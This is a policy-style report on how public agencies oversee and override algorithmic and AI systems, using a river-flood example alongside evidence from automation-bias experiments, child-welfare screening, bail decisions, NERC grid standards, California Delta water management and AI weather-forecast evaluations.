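Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Staff who override half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones correct 50 errors and create 45, which leaves 95 errors instead of 100. If they override 10% of the right ones instead, they still correct 50 errors but create 90, which leaves 140.

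The answer changes when some errors cost more than others. In the river example, the dam authority's figures imply that overriding a mistaken recommendation to hold the water gains $3 million ($4 million of damage avoided, less $1 million of lost water), while a needless release loses $1 million. If the system is right 90% of the time, overrides break even when staff are only three times as likely to override its wrong recommendations as its right ones.

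### Do people defer too much?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. A strong automation bias would make *g* very small. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. Some learned the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

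Participants in the first two experiments (605 and 904 people) didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second, however, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The third experiment, the only one with civil servants, had 1,345 participants and found neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits, had made the officials more alert to discrimination.

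These experiments compared an algorithm with a human expert, so they can't rule out that people defer too much to both. The decisions were also hypothetical, and an officer with many real alerts to clear by a deadline may behave differently.

Another Dutch experiment, *‘Just like I thought’*, gave police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers tended to trust and follow recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. People who behave like this will correct the system when their intuition is better than its output, but they'll also reject good recommendations that contradict their intuition.

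### Evidence from real decisions

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided an unusually good test of whether overrides help. Staff there answer calls about possible child abuse and decide which ones the county should investigate. They see a risk score from 1 to 20, which a machine-learning model calculates from public records. For a time, data errors made some displayed scores wrong, so researchers could later compare the wrong scores with the correct ones.

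Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the system when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Staff had other information, including what the caller had told them, which probably helped them notice when a score didn't fit.

A later study of the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, estimates that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation. The staff's decisions reduced it to 9%. But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes, and the study's results on accuracy were more mixed.

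Judges' overrides have a worse record. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023) examined decisions on whether to release defendants before trial. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on accuracy and fairness. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to dramatic events.

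*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result from a randomised trial that compared bail decisions made with and without a risk tool's recommendations. The recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, but letting the tool decide alone would have made them less accurate. The two studies used different courts, tools and judges, so neither gives a general figure for how often an official should be able to overrule a machine.

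*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) cites a broader review of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024). The review found that, on average, people working with AI didn't outperform whichever of the two did better alone, although the results varied with the task. An agency that finds its staff do better with a system than without it therefore also has to check whether the system would have done better without the staff.

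None of these studies concerns floods or traffic. A flood forecaster learns within days whether the river rose, whereas a judge who detains someone never learns what that person would have done if released. Faster feedback should make it easier to learn when to override, but large floods are so rare that an officer may see only one or two in a career.

### Is human oversight a false comfort?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and finds that people are generally unable to do the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it anyway makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility by blaming the person who was supposed to catch the errors. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get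 public approval before using the algorithm.

The Allegheny evidence counts against the first claim if Green means that people can't catch errors at all, because trained staff did notice bad scores in ordinary work. Green's demand for evidence is still justified, because nobody could have known in advance whether a county's staff would act like the Allegheny screeners or like most of the judges. The arithmetic above also supports it, since as a system gets more accurate, people who override it at the same rate as before can start to do more harm than good.

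### What an override needs

The FedScoop commentary *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* warns that a reviewer may lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge a system, and the cases above show why each of these matters.

Without information that the system doesn't already use, officials have little basis for telling its right outputs from its wrong ones. They also need to know the output's weaknesses, but Hill describes how caveats can disappear as analysis passes from one competent person to the next. A hydrologist might write "30%, but the upstream gauge failed at noon", a colleague might shorten this to "30%", and the director who approves the release would never learn about the gauge. Hill offers a theory and does not measure how often this happens. One simple remedy is to include a required field for known faults in the message that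 asks for a decision.

The person who can override the system needs enough *time* to check the evidence as well as to act. The Lake Ontario board usually has days to consider a release. Agencies should stop counting the person as a safeguard when the warning time is too short for a useful check, as it is with earthquake alerts.

*Competence* includes knowing how to run the system and how to stop or correct it. Hawaii had replaced its alert software in mid-December 2017, a month before the false alert, and many staff thought their training on it was inadequate. Agencies should rehearse overrides, cancellations and suspensions as often as they rehearse normal operation. They should also allow for differences between people, since a few of the judges overrode well and most did not.

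Officials also need *protection from blame*. An official who wrongly overrides the system may have to defend the decision alone, while one who wrongly follows it can say that everyone relied on it. None of the studies above isolates this effect, but it could plausibly discourage good overrides. Written triggers like those at Lake Ontario help because they show that a board was entitled to depart from the plan, even if people dislike the result. Agencies can also judge an override by what the official knew at the time.

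If only overrides require a written explanation, staff will find it easier to agree with the system. Agencies should therefore also review a random sample of the outputs that nobody overrode. They need that sample anyway to estimate *g*. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, the override log would include the 50 errors that staff corrected and the 45 they created, but the 50 they missed would all be among the outputs they accepted.

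## Whose instruction prevails when agencies disagree?

In the river example, the dam authority wants to release water at a 30% chance of a flood, and the environmental regulator would refuse. Both accept the model's forecast, so a right to override the model wouldn't help either of them.

Agencies can settle disagreements over instructions with a *fixed order of authority*, in which everyone knows beforehand whose instruction the others must follow, or with an *escalation ladder*, in which officials who can't agree pass the matter to more senior people, who try again. The North American power grid uses a fixed order. California uses a ladder for disagreements about running the pumps and reservoirs that supply much of the state.

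### The grid's chain of command

Electricity flows across the boundaries between utilities, so a fault in one company's territory can black out another's. On August 14, 2003, failing power lines in Ohio set off a blackout that hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The industry's reliability rules were then voluntary. Congress made them mandatory in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) under that section in 2006, as NERC recounts in comments to the Department of Energy. NERC writes the standards, and FERC approves them for the United States.

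A *reliability coordinator* oversees the grid across a whole region. One of them, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. NERC's *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2017) sets out three duties:

1. The coordinator must act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by issuing *operating instructions* to others.
2. Whoever receives an instruction must comply, unless that is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements.
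3. Anyone who can't carry out an instruction must tell the coordinator as soon as they realise it.

A coordinator that does nothing breaks the standard, as does a utility that refuses an instruction without a valid reason. NERC classifies every breach of these duties as "severe", with no lower category for a utility that reports late.

NERC's glossary counts a command to change or preserve the state of the grid as an instruction, but not a discussion of possible solutions. An engineer can therefore argue with the coordinator about the options without disobeying, but must comply once the coordinator gives a command.

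Section 215 also covers publicly owned utilities, so a coordinator that is not a public agency can give orders to a public agency. The New York Independent System Operator, a non-profit corporation, coordinates the state's grid, and the New York Power Authority, a state body, runs the American half of the Moses-Saunders dam. Suppose the grid operator told the Power Authority to generate more electricity at the dam, which would release more water than the Lake Ontario board allowed. The Power Authority could refuse because complying would break a regulatory requirement, but it would have to report the refusal immediately.

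### Why a refusal has to be quick

Grid operators have limits on how much power can safely flow through particular lines and equipment, and they call the most important ones *interconnection reliability operating limits*. Exceeding one could cause instability or a chain of outages, which is how a local fault becomes a regional blackout. Operators may exceed each limit only for a set time, which can be no longer than 30 minutes, according to the NERC definitions in ps-wiki's *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit*.

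Suppose a line is overloaded by 150 megawatts and the coordinator has the full 30 minutes to fix it. A power station that can reduce its output by 10 megawatts a minute needs 15 minutes to clear the overload. If the coordinator calls the station after five minutes, the overload ends at minute 20. If the station refuses within a minute because a valve has jammed, the coordinator can call an equally fast station and still clear the overload by about minute 22. But if the first station spends 12 minutes investigating the valve before refusing, the second can't finish until after minute 30. The coordinator might then have to cut off customers to protect the grid.

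When NERC asked FERC to approve the standards on operating limits, it described "a clean division of responsibilities", under which the coordinator manages the limits that protect the wider grid and each transmission operator manages the other limits on its own system. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits* (2011) approved the standards, which were meant to ensure that coordinators have the data they need and act promptly. The coordinator therefore makes the final decision on dangers that cross boundaries, while local operators can deal with a local overload without asking anyone.

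### Repeating the instruction back

A chain of command can fail if the receiver mishears an instruction, so NERC's communications standard, COM-002-4, requires operators to confirm spoken instructions in three steps during an emergency. The sender gives the instruction, the receiver repeats it (not necessarily word for word), and the sender confirms that the repetition is correct or gives the instruction again. If nobody responds or the receiver doesn't understand, the sender must take another action.

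Repeating an instruction back takes a few seconds and catches errors that a simple "OK" would miss. A dam officer told to release "fifteen" cubic metres per second might hear "fifty", and both officers could end the call believing they had agreed. This check would also have helped in Valencia, where the river authority e-mailed the flow in the Poyo ravine to everyone and never learned whether anyone had read it. Repeating an instruction correctly shows that both people are talking about the same instruction, but not that the instruction is wise.

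### When two coordinators disagree

No coordinator outranks its neighbours, so the chain of command can't settle a dispute between them. Under NERC's *IRO-014-3*, if neighbouring coordinators disagree about whether an emergency exists, those it would affect must operate as though it does. The coordinator that identified the emergency writes the plan, and the others must carry it out, with the same exceptions for actions that are impossible or unlawful. If coordinators disagree over a limit on shared equipment, a related standard, *IRO-009-2*, requires every coordinator responsible for that equipment to use the most restrictive figure.

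These rules can settle an argument without anyone deciding who is right. They would be easy to abuse if coordinators gained much by declaring emergencies, but all of them lose if the grid fails, and an unnecessary precaution usually does far less harm than a blackout. Agencies with conflicting aims don't have such an obvious safe option. In the river example, treating the situation as an emergency could mean releasing water to protect the town or holding it back to protect the fish.

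### What NERC and its partners say about AI

Using AI doesn't change who must obey whom under these standards. A coordinator that relies on a learned model still has to issue the instruction itself, and the utility can refuse it on the same grounds as before.

T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, thinks understanding the benefits and risks of AI will be critical as utilities adopt it more widely. NERC is a founding member of that initiative, SAFERai.power, along with more than two dozen utilities, grid operators and technology companies. The members plan to describe how AI systems can fail, define levels of autonomy, and publish an open-source toolkit for judging whether a system is ready for operational use.

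Texas RE, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, classes AI as a moderate risk to reliability (Dziho, 2026). Its presentation, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI as a tool, not a replacement for engineers or operators, and recommends fitting it into NERC's existing framework. In the presentation's diagram of real-time use, an operator reviews each prediction before anyone makes a decision.

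One of Dziho's demonstrations shows why that review matters. He trained a model to predict which points on a small test network were at risk of abnormal voltage. It classified 38 of 45 points (84%) correctly but missed five of the 21 at-risk points. An operator who looked only at the points the model flagged would not have checked those five. The model was a proof of concept that used a single snapshot of the network, so these figures don't show how well a control room's own tools perform.

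Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, found a different problem in thousands of simulations of a power grid. Overall performance began to slip as more of the grid's operators gained AI. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* explains that operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and operators without it struggled to understand and respond to those actions. A fixed order could reduce this problem if the coordinator had to approve unusual actions. But the coordinator would also have to understand those actions, perhaps in only a few minutes.

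NERC is still revising its standards, but the changes under way in summer 2026 don't concern AI. PJM's *Reliability Compliance Update* (2026) lists a July and August ballot on two of the standards, FAC-011-5 and TOP-003-9. Part of the work is to include solar plants, batteries and small local generators in operators' studies and monitoring. This could affect which dangers a coordinator sees, but it doesn't change the duty to obey.

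### The Delta's six agencies

The Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers meet in a delta east of San Francisco Bay. Two large projects pump water from its southern edge. The federal Bureau of Reclamation runs the Central Valley Project, and the California Department of Water Resources runs the State Water Project. Their pumps can reverse the flow in two nearby channels, Old River and Middle River, which can draw fish towards the pumps.

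Three agencies protect those fish. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service is responsible for the delta smelt, a small, very rare fish, and the National Marine Fisheries Service is responsible for salmon and other species that migrate to the sea. The California Department of Fish and Wildlife enforces the state's own endangered species law. A sixth agency, the State Water Resources Control Board, regulates water rights and water quality. Its Decision 1641 limits how salty the water can be at particular places and times of year, according to Qi (2021). Sea water moves inland when too little fresh water flows out, so the projects may have to pump less or release more water from their reservoirs to meet those limits.

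No official below president or governor is in charge of all six agencies. The Bureau of Reclamation and the Fish and Wildlife Service are part of the Department of the Interior, the National Marine Fisheries Service is part of the Department of Commerce, and California's agencies answer to the state. The Interior Secretary could settle a dispute between the first two but cannot give orders to the California Department of Fish and Wildlife.

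### From the technical teams to the directors

Suppose biologists find young smelt near the pumps in February. The Fish and Wildlife Service wants the projects to pump less. The projects' engineers think the fish are still far enough away, and every day of reduced pumping means less water for farms and cities.

The specialists discuss this first. Separate teams monitor smelt and salmon, and the agencies assess possible actions every week during the management season for the Old and Middle River (OMR) channels, generally November to June. The Bureau of Reclamation's *OMR Management Guidance Document* describes how those assessments go to the Water Operations Management Team, a group of managers from the agencies. According to the Bureau's *Water Operations Management Team* page, the managers try to resolve disagreements within the technical teams and send policy decisions to the agencies'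 directors where necessary.

The main deadlines are therefore weekly. In late 2025 the managers met every Wednesday from 1:00 to 1:50 p.m. A dispute that began on a Monday would reach them within two days, but one that began on a Thursday would wait six days unless they held a special meeting. A week is much longer than the 30 minutes allowed on the grid. It can be acceptable for a gradual change in pumping, but it would be far too slow for fish already at the pumps, so the operators also need limits that apply without a meeting. A weekly meeting also doesn't by itself oblige the directors to answer by any particular time, so agencies that copy this ladder should give the directors a deadline too.

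The managers may usually have little to escalate. They referred nothing to the directors on November 12, December 3 or December 10, 2025. At the first of these meetings, none of the six agencies had updates or items for discussion, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Water Operations Management Team Notes* (2025). Three meetings early in the season are too few to show how the escalation process works in a serious dispute, but they suggest that the agencies use it largely to keep each other informed, which could prevent some disputes.

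On December 3 the National Marine Fisheries Service asked whether either project owed the other water. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's notes, the federal project owed the state project about 16,000 acre-feet, and planned cuts in pumping were reducing the debt. The two projects share responsibility for meeting the Delta's needs under a long-standing agreement, and one can do more than its share now and recover the water later. Their engineers don't have to settle every imbalance the same day because one acre-foot of water can replace another. The river regulator couldn't accept a similar trade if a surge wiped out a rare fish population, because fewer releases next year wouldn't restore it.

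The directors also can't negotiate away some requirements. The federal fish agencies set conditions under the Endangered Species Act, the state fish agency issues a permit for the State Water Project, and the water board's limits apply to both projects. The escalation ladder is for choices within those limits, such as how much to reduce pumping and when.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deliver more water from the Central Valley Project. The Bureau of Reclamation then prepared a new operations plan, which it adopted in December in its *Action 5 Record of Decision* (2025). The plan comes with a programme for *adaptive management*, in which the agencies change operations as they learn from the results.

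A federal decision can't change a state permit. If federal rules allow more pumping and state rules don't, the two projects can face different limits at almost the same place, even though their pumps affect the same fish. Changing the plan can therefore create new disputes that need escalation, even when the same people handle them.

The ladder was also changing. A week after discussing the coming decision, the managers were arranging the first meeting of a new group, FAWOG, for December 17. The Fish and Wildlife Service asked whether it would include "Interested Parties", meaning people from outside the agencies. The Bureau of Reclamation replied that it eventually would, but that bringing them in would take time. Farmers, cities and conservation groups may know things that the agencies don't, and an objection is easier to deal with before a decision than in court afterwards. But they also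 have a lot to gain or lose, so the agencies should make clear whether outsiders can only give advice or can also delay a decision.

The Bureau's page about the management team still describes the team's work under federal opinions from 2019 and a decision from 2020. A new manager who relied on that page could follow an out-of-date procedure. Agencies should put a date and a replacement notice on any published description of who decides.

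In February 2026 Westlands Water District, which receives water from the federal project, complained to the state water board about a rule that the ladder can't change. The rule, a condition in Decision 1641, increases the required flow of fresh water out of the Delta. Heavy rain around New Year had been followed by dry weather, and the snowpack had fallen to 56% of normal for the date. The district's *Westlands Letter to SWRCB re Port Chicago Standard* (2026) argues that the extra outflow would mean less pumping and more releases from reservoirs, and that "inflexible triggers" produce unreasonable results in such a year.

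Westlands would benefit from a weaker rule, but the criticism of fixed triggers in its letter is reasonable, because a few wet weeks can set off a requirement that lasts into a drought. Supporters of outflow for the fish could answer that the limits are most useful in dry years, when pressure to pump is greatest. The project managers can't settle this disagreement, since only the water board can change its own conditions.

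### What the shared models do

The agencies also share computer models. CalSim 3 simulates how the two projects would store, release and divide water under a given set of rules. Most of it applies physical relationships and operating rules that people wrote. It needs salinity values to check whether the projects are meeting Decision 1641, but it doesn't calculate how salt moves through the Delta's channels.

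A more detailed model, DSM2, does calculate salinity, but it is too slow to run inside CalSim. Testing ten pumping levels in each month of a 100-year study would require 12,000 salinity estimates. The California Department of Water Resources therefore uses a *neural network*, a model that learns a relationship from examples. According to the department's *MSO Newsletter* (2024), the network takes the same sorts of input as DSM2, such as river flows, pumping and tides, and learns to predict the salinity that DSM2 would calculate.

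*Application of TensorFlow Trained Artificial Neural Network (ANN) Model to Estimate Salinity* (Wimalaratne, Zamanisabzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of the network, which also estimates *X2*, the distance inland from the Golden Gate at which salinity near the bottom reaches two parts per thousand. *Artificial Neural Network Architecture* (Wimalaratne and Zamanisabzi, 2024) gives compliance with rules such as Decision 1641 as the reason for the network.

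This gives the agencies a common estimate of how a proposed rule would affect water supplies and salinity. Qi describes CalSim and DSM2 as tools for planning studies, so they are mainly useful for disputes over the next decade's rules rather than next week's pumping. They also can't determine how much water should be used to protect smelt.

The network is also least reliable in some of the conditions where disputes are likely. *Generalizing Salinity-Outflow Surrogates in CalSim* (Ateljevich, Tomkovic and Ruso, 2025) notes that DSM2 has limited use for higher sea levels and for droughts worse than any on record. A network trained to copy DSM2 can't be expected to do better. The paper also describes the training inputs taken from CalSim as "compliance limited". This presumably means that the simulated projects nearly always obeyed the salinity rules, so the training data included few examples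 of what happens when they don't. Agencies deciding whether to relax a limit in an extreme drought would be using the network in a situation it had hardly been trained on. They should check such a case with a more detailed model before accepting the network's estimate as a shared basis for their decision.

### Both methods on the river

On the figures used earlier, a full release at 30% avoids $1.2 million of damage on average and costs $1 million in lost water, or $1.6 million counting harm to the river. The alert arrives at 22:00, the flood is due at 04:00, and the release takes three hours.

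| Arrangement | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Dam authority prevails | The release starts at 23:00 | Once harm to the river counts, the release loses $400,000 on average |
| Regulator prevails | It refuses by midnight, and the gates stay shut | The town is exposed if the forecast gets worse too late |
| Ladder | Directors have from midnight to 01:00 to agree | Without agreement, the regulator's refusal stands |

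The ladder gets people from both agencies talking, so they may find an option that neither fixed order would produce. Suppose a smaller release would cost $500,000 in lost water and only $100,000 in harm to the river, because a gentler flow strands fewer fish, and would avoid $2.4 million of damage if the flood came. At a 30% chance of flooding, it avoids $720,000 on average. The regulator, which counts both costs, comes out $120,000 ahead, so it can consent. The dam authority, which counts only the lost water, comes out $220,000 ahead, slightly better than the $200,000 it expects from a full release. Both agencies therefore prefer the smaller release to their own first choice.

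But finding it takes time. With five hours' warning instead of six, the regulator's refusal would arrive just as the full release had to start, leaving the directors no time. Calling the regulator earlier would gain 40 minutes, but the directors would still need to be awake, reachable and familiar with the river.

A fixed order is more attractive when delay removes options. Suppose the agencies are still arguing when the forecast jumps to 60% at 01:30. Both now want a full release, which would be worth $800,000 on average after counting the harm to the river, but it can no longer finish before the flood arrives. If the dam authority had prevailed from the start, the release would have started at 23:00. The risk of losing options this way is the strongest argument for putting one agency in charge on nights with little warning, and it is stronger still when lives are at risk.

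The dam authority still can't put itself in charge, because the law requires the regulator's consent. Neither a software setting nor an agreement signed by the dam authority can remove that requirement. Even if the agencies copied the grid's rules and a new river coordinator ordered the release, the dam authority would have to refuse, because a release without consent would break a regulatory requirement. NERC's exceptions cover this case, so the regulator's refusal prevails at 30%.

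Only a legislature could change that, as Congress did when it put public utilities under the grid standards. It might let a flood commissioner order releases when the probability of flooding exceeds a set level, whether or not the regulator agrees. Legislators should be slow to do this, because they made the regulator independent so that it could refuse a release even when others had good reasons to want one. The case for an override is stronger on the grid, because a utility that obeys also benefits from avoiding the blackout, while a release that saves the town's shops does nothing for the fish.

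The agencies could combine the two methods under their existing powers. They could let the duty officers and directors negotiate until 01:00, when a full release would have to start, and agree that the regulator's last answer stands after that. The duty officers would repeat that answer back to each other, including the size of any release, so that nobody opened the gates based on an option the directors had only discussed. The city wouldn't have to wait for this process before issuing a warning, because its threshold for a warning is 5% and neither of the other agencies has the power to refuse it.

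## What changes when the system is a learned model or an AI agent?

In the river example, the agencies have so far argued about what to do at a 30% chance of a flood. If the forecasting office uses a learned model, retraining it can change the 30% itself, and therefore every decision the agencies have tied to that figure.

### An update that improves the average

Suppose the forecasting office tests its old model and a retrained version on 1,000 wet evenings from the past:

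| Kind of evening | Evenings | Floods | Old forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rain | 900 | 18 (2%) | 10% | 3% |
| Big storm | 100 | 30 (30%) | 30% | 22% |

The office compares the old and new models with the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a flood as 1 and no flood as 0. A lower score is better. The old model scores 0.044 and the new one 0.039, an improvement of about 11%. All the improvement comes from the ordinary evenings, and the new model's forecasts for big storms are slightly worse.

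The update changes what the agencies do, although none of them has changed a rule. The city, which warns residents at 5%, benefits because it stops issuing warnings on 900 evenings when they cost more than they saved, and it still warns people before big storms. But the dam authority acts at 25%, so it no longer releases water before any of the big storms. The regulator's alert is also set at 25%, so nobody wakes its duty officer. The smaller release that suited both agencies at 30% is no longer worthwhile for the regulator at 22%, because it avoids an average of $528,000 in damage and the regulator counts its cost as $600,000.

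If only 22 of the 100 big storms had caused floods, the new forecast would be right and the dam authority would have been releasing water too readily. The average score would improve in that case too, so the dam authority can't use it to tell whether the update helps. It needs separate results for forecasts near its own threshold and a list of the past decisions the update would have changed.

The office would need about 240 storms to tell a true rate of 30% from one of 22%, if it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Even 100 storms are too few, and a month's trial beside the old model can't include 240. The office can also rerun both versions on past storms, but only those it left out of the training data, much as the Lake Mendocino researchers tested their curve on other years.

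### The model is only part of the version

The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) gives agencies across Europe a shared flood forecast based on several weather models. On September 10, 2025, an AI model replaced one of the physics-based forecasts that feed it. Zsoter, Chevallier and colleagues explain in *AI takes CEMS flood forecasting into a new era* that the AI forecast inherited its predecessor's weight in the flood warning process. The developers plan to recalculate the weights once they have enough AI forecasts to judge. This is reasonable as a temporary arrangement, but until then the weight reflects the accuracy of the old model.

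Alerts can also change when the model doesn't. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2024) described new criteria for sending flood notifications in its notes on an earlier EFAS release, and stated that the release did not affect the modelling results. Users could try it on a test platform for about a month beforehand. A version number should therefore cover the inputs, weights and alert rules as well as the model, and every forecast should include it. Otherwise, an agency that asks why it received no alert may be told only that the model hasn't changed.

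### Notice, trials and the way back

ECMWF also runs its own AI weather models, and on May 12, 2026 it upgraded them and its physics-based system together. It had little choice, because the AI ensemble starts each forecast from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather, and ECMWF (2026) found that the old AI version performed worse when it started from the new system's data. Upgrading one model can therefore make another perform worse, even when nobody has changed the other model.

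Users had plenty of warning. According to its timeline, ECMWF announced the physics upgrade in September 2025 and ran the new system in parallel with the old one from February. The AI models had a shorter final test phase of about one working month. ECMWF (2026) instructed all users to test the new data. Some seemingly trivial changes could stop a forecast from arriving. For example, parts of some file names changed from upper to lower case, so a program that looks for the old names could fail to find the files.

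The same upgrade shows why returning to an earlier version can be hard. If the new AI ensemble had failed in June, restoring only the old one would have brought back the poor performance ECMWF had found in testing. A proper return would also have required the old physics-based data. The forecasting office should keep the old model, its inputs and its alert rules together, and practise restoring them before the update goes live.

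American users had less formal notice of a change to the National Weather Service's AI global model. The service's notice, *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026), went out at 19:20 UTC on July 27, but the upgrade took effect with that day's 12:00 UTC forecast. The service may have told users earlier in other ways. The model's developers had changed how they trained it and expected better forecasts of rain and tropical cyclone intensity.

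The National Weather Service's general rules are stricter than this case suggests. Its *National Public Information Statements and Service Change Notices* (2024) requires a comment period, which should last at least 30 days, before substantial changes, and sets minimum notice for many of them. An official who wants to give less notice needs a director's approval, and a staff shortage isn't an acceptable reason. Urgent operational needs override these rules, which is sensible because a fix for a model that is missing floods shouldn't have to wait 30 days. *Communicating NCEP Model Upgrades* describes an older practice of giving about five weeks' notice and letting users test parallel data.

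However, a change that requires no action by users has no minimum notice period. The July notice doesn't give its category, but this exemption is risky for a learned model. Better rain forecasts may require no new software at a dam, but they can still move a flood forecast across a threshold. Agencies should count reviewing a threshold as an action, so that the minimum notice period applies to these changes.

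They also have to decide whether affected agencies must approve an update. Giving each agency a veto could let the regulator keep everyone on an inferior model, but without vetoes the forecasting office can change the dam authority's decisions without its consent. One compromise is to run both versions for a fixed period, during which each agency checks its thresholds and can ask to keep the old forecast a little longer. During that time, though, the dam authority might be acting on a forecast of 30% and the city on one of 22%, so the agencies need to know which version each is using and when the old one ends.

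### When the world changes and the model doesn't

A model can also become less accurate without an update, because current conditions no longer resemble its training data. This is called *drift*. If a wildfire burns the hills above the river, for example, rain will run off faster than it did in the years the model learned from, and the model's forecasts may be too low.

Drift can go unnoticed, so someone has to check for it. The forecasting office can add up its forecast probabilities of minor floods over a winter and compare the total with the number that occurred. If the probabilities add up to 12 floods and 18 occur, the ratio of 1.5 suggests that the forecasts are too low, though a gap that large would arise by chance roughly 6% of the time even if the forecasts were accurate. Large floods are too rare for this check, and a model that does well on minor floods may still fail on large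 ones.

In June 2026 the National Weather Service added public web pages that track the accuracy of its AI models (*Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification*, 2026). Pages like these help agencies that lack the staff to check a national model themselves. But a model can become more accurate nationally and less accurate on one river, so local agencies need to keep their own records of its accuracy.

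### Can a learned model forecast a record?

A learned model may perform poorly when a flood or heatwave is larger than any in its training data. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes the first global study of this question, by Zhang and colleagues (2026), which found evidence of this. Compared with ECMWF's physics-based forecast, three AI models underestimated how often weather records were broken and by how much.

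Those models each gave a single forecast, and developers usually train such models to minimise the squared error. This rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the river will peak at 2 metres and a 20% chance that it will peak at 6. The average is 2.8 metres. If the town floods at 4 metres, the forecast shows no flood, although the risk is four times the city's threshold for a warning. A model could produce this forecast even if it estimated the chance of a flood exactly.

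Recent studies are much more favourable to newer AI models that produce an ensemble of scenarios, as ECMWF's physics-based system does. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models with ECMWF's ensemble over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every scenario in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the two AI ensembles.

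Much of that gap closes when forecasters correct the physics ensemble statistically, as many weather services do. The corrected version missed only 9–16% of records. But it overestimated the risk: in its three-day forecasts, records occurred only about 72% as often as predicted. For the AI ensembles the ratio was between 94% and 97%, so an agency could use their probabilities with little adjustment.

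Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, also in 2022, on records broken by increasingly large margins. The AI kept its advantage for heat and cold at almost every margin, but its advantage for wind shrank as the margin and the forecast period grew. They also re-examined single forecasts for 2020 and found that the ranking of the models could reverse depending on which dataset was used to represent the real weather.

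Which weather model appears better depends partly on the choice of score. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three single-forecast AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model. The physics model tended to do best on scores that counted only the occasions when a record was broken, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also penalised false alarms. The AI models tended to miss records, and the physics model tended to raise false alarms. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that, after statistical correction, single AI forecasts often contain more information about extremes than the physics-based forecast.

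Agencies should therefore choose a score that reflects how much each kind of error matters to them. The city might accept a model that raises many false alarms, while the dam authority would reject it.

None of these four studies tests flood forecasts, and good results for heat may not carry over to rain. A heatwave can cover half a continent, while a storm that floods a ravine may be smaller than one square of a model's grid. Zsoter and colleagues report that ECMWF's single AI forecast improved rain forecasts mainly several days ahead. It helped less with extreme events, largely because its grid squares were about 28 kilometres wide, compared with 9 for the physics-based model. A flood agency has good reason to add an AI ensemble to its physics-based forecasts, but much less reason to replace them.

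### What CISA and its allies recommend

On December 3, 2025, the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six allied countries published voluntary guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the equipment and software that control physical processes such as dams, water treatment and traffic signals. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning protection from physical harm.

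Three of its recommendations apply directly to a system that can open gates:

- Limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.
- Set performance and safety thresholds at which the equipment returns to conventional automation or manual control.
- Plan how to bypass or replace the AI, so that its failure doesn't stop essential operations.

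At the dam, the second recommendation might mean that automatic releases stop if the upstream gauge fails or the drift ratio goes above 1.5. Staff would then go back to running the gates by the written operating rules, so they must still know how to use those rules. CISA warns that people who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it.

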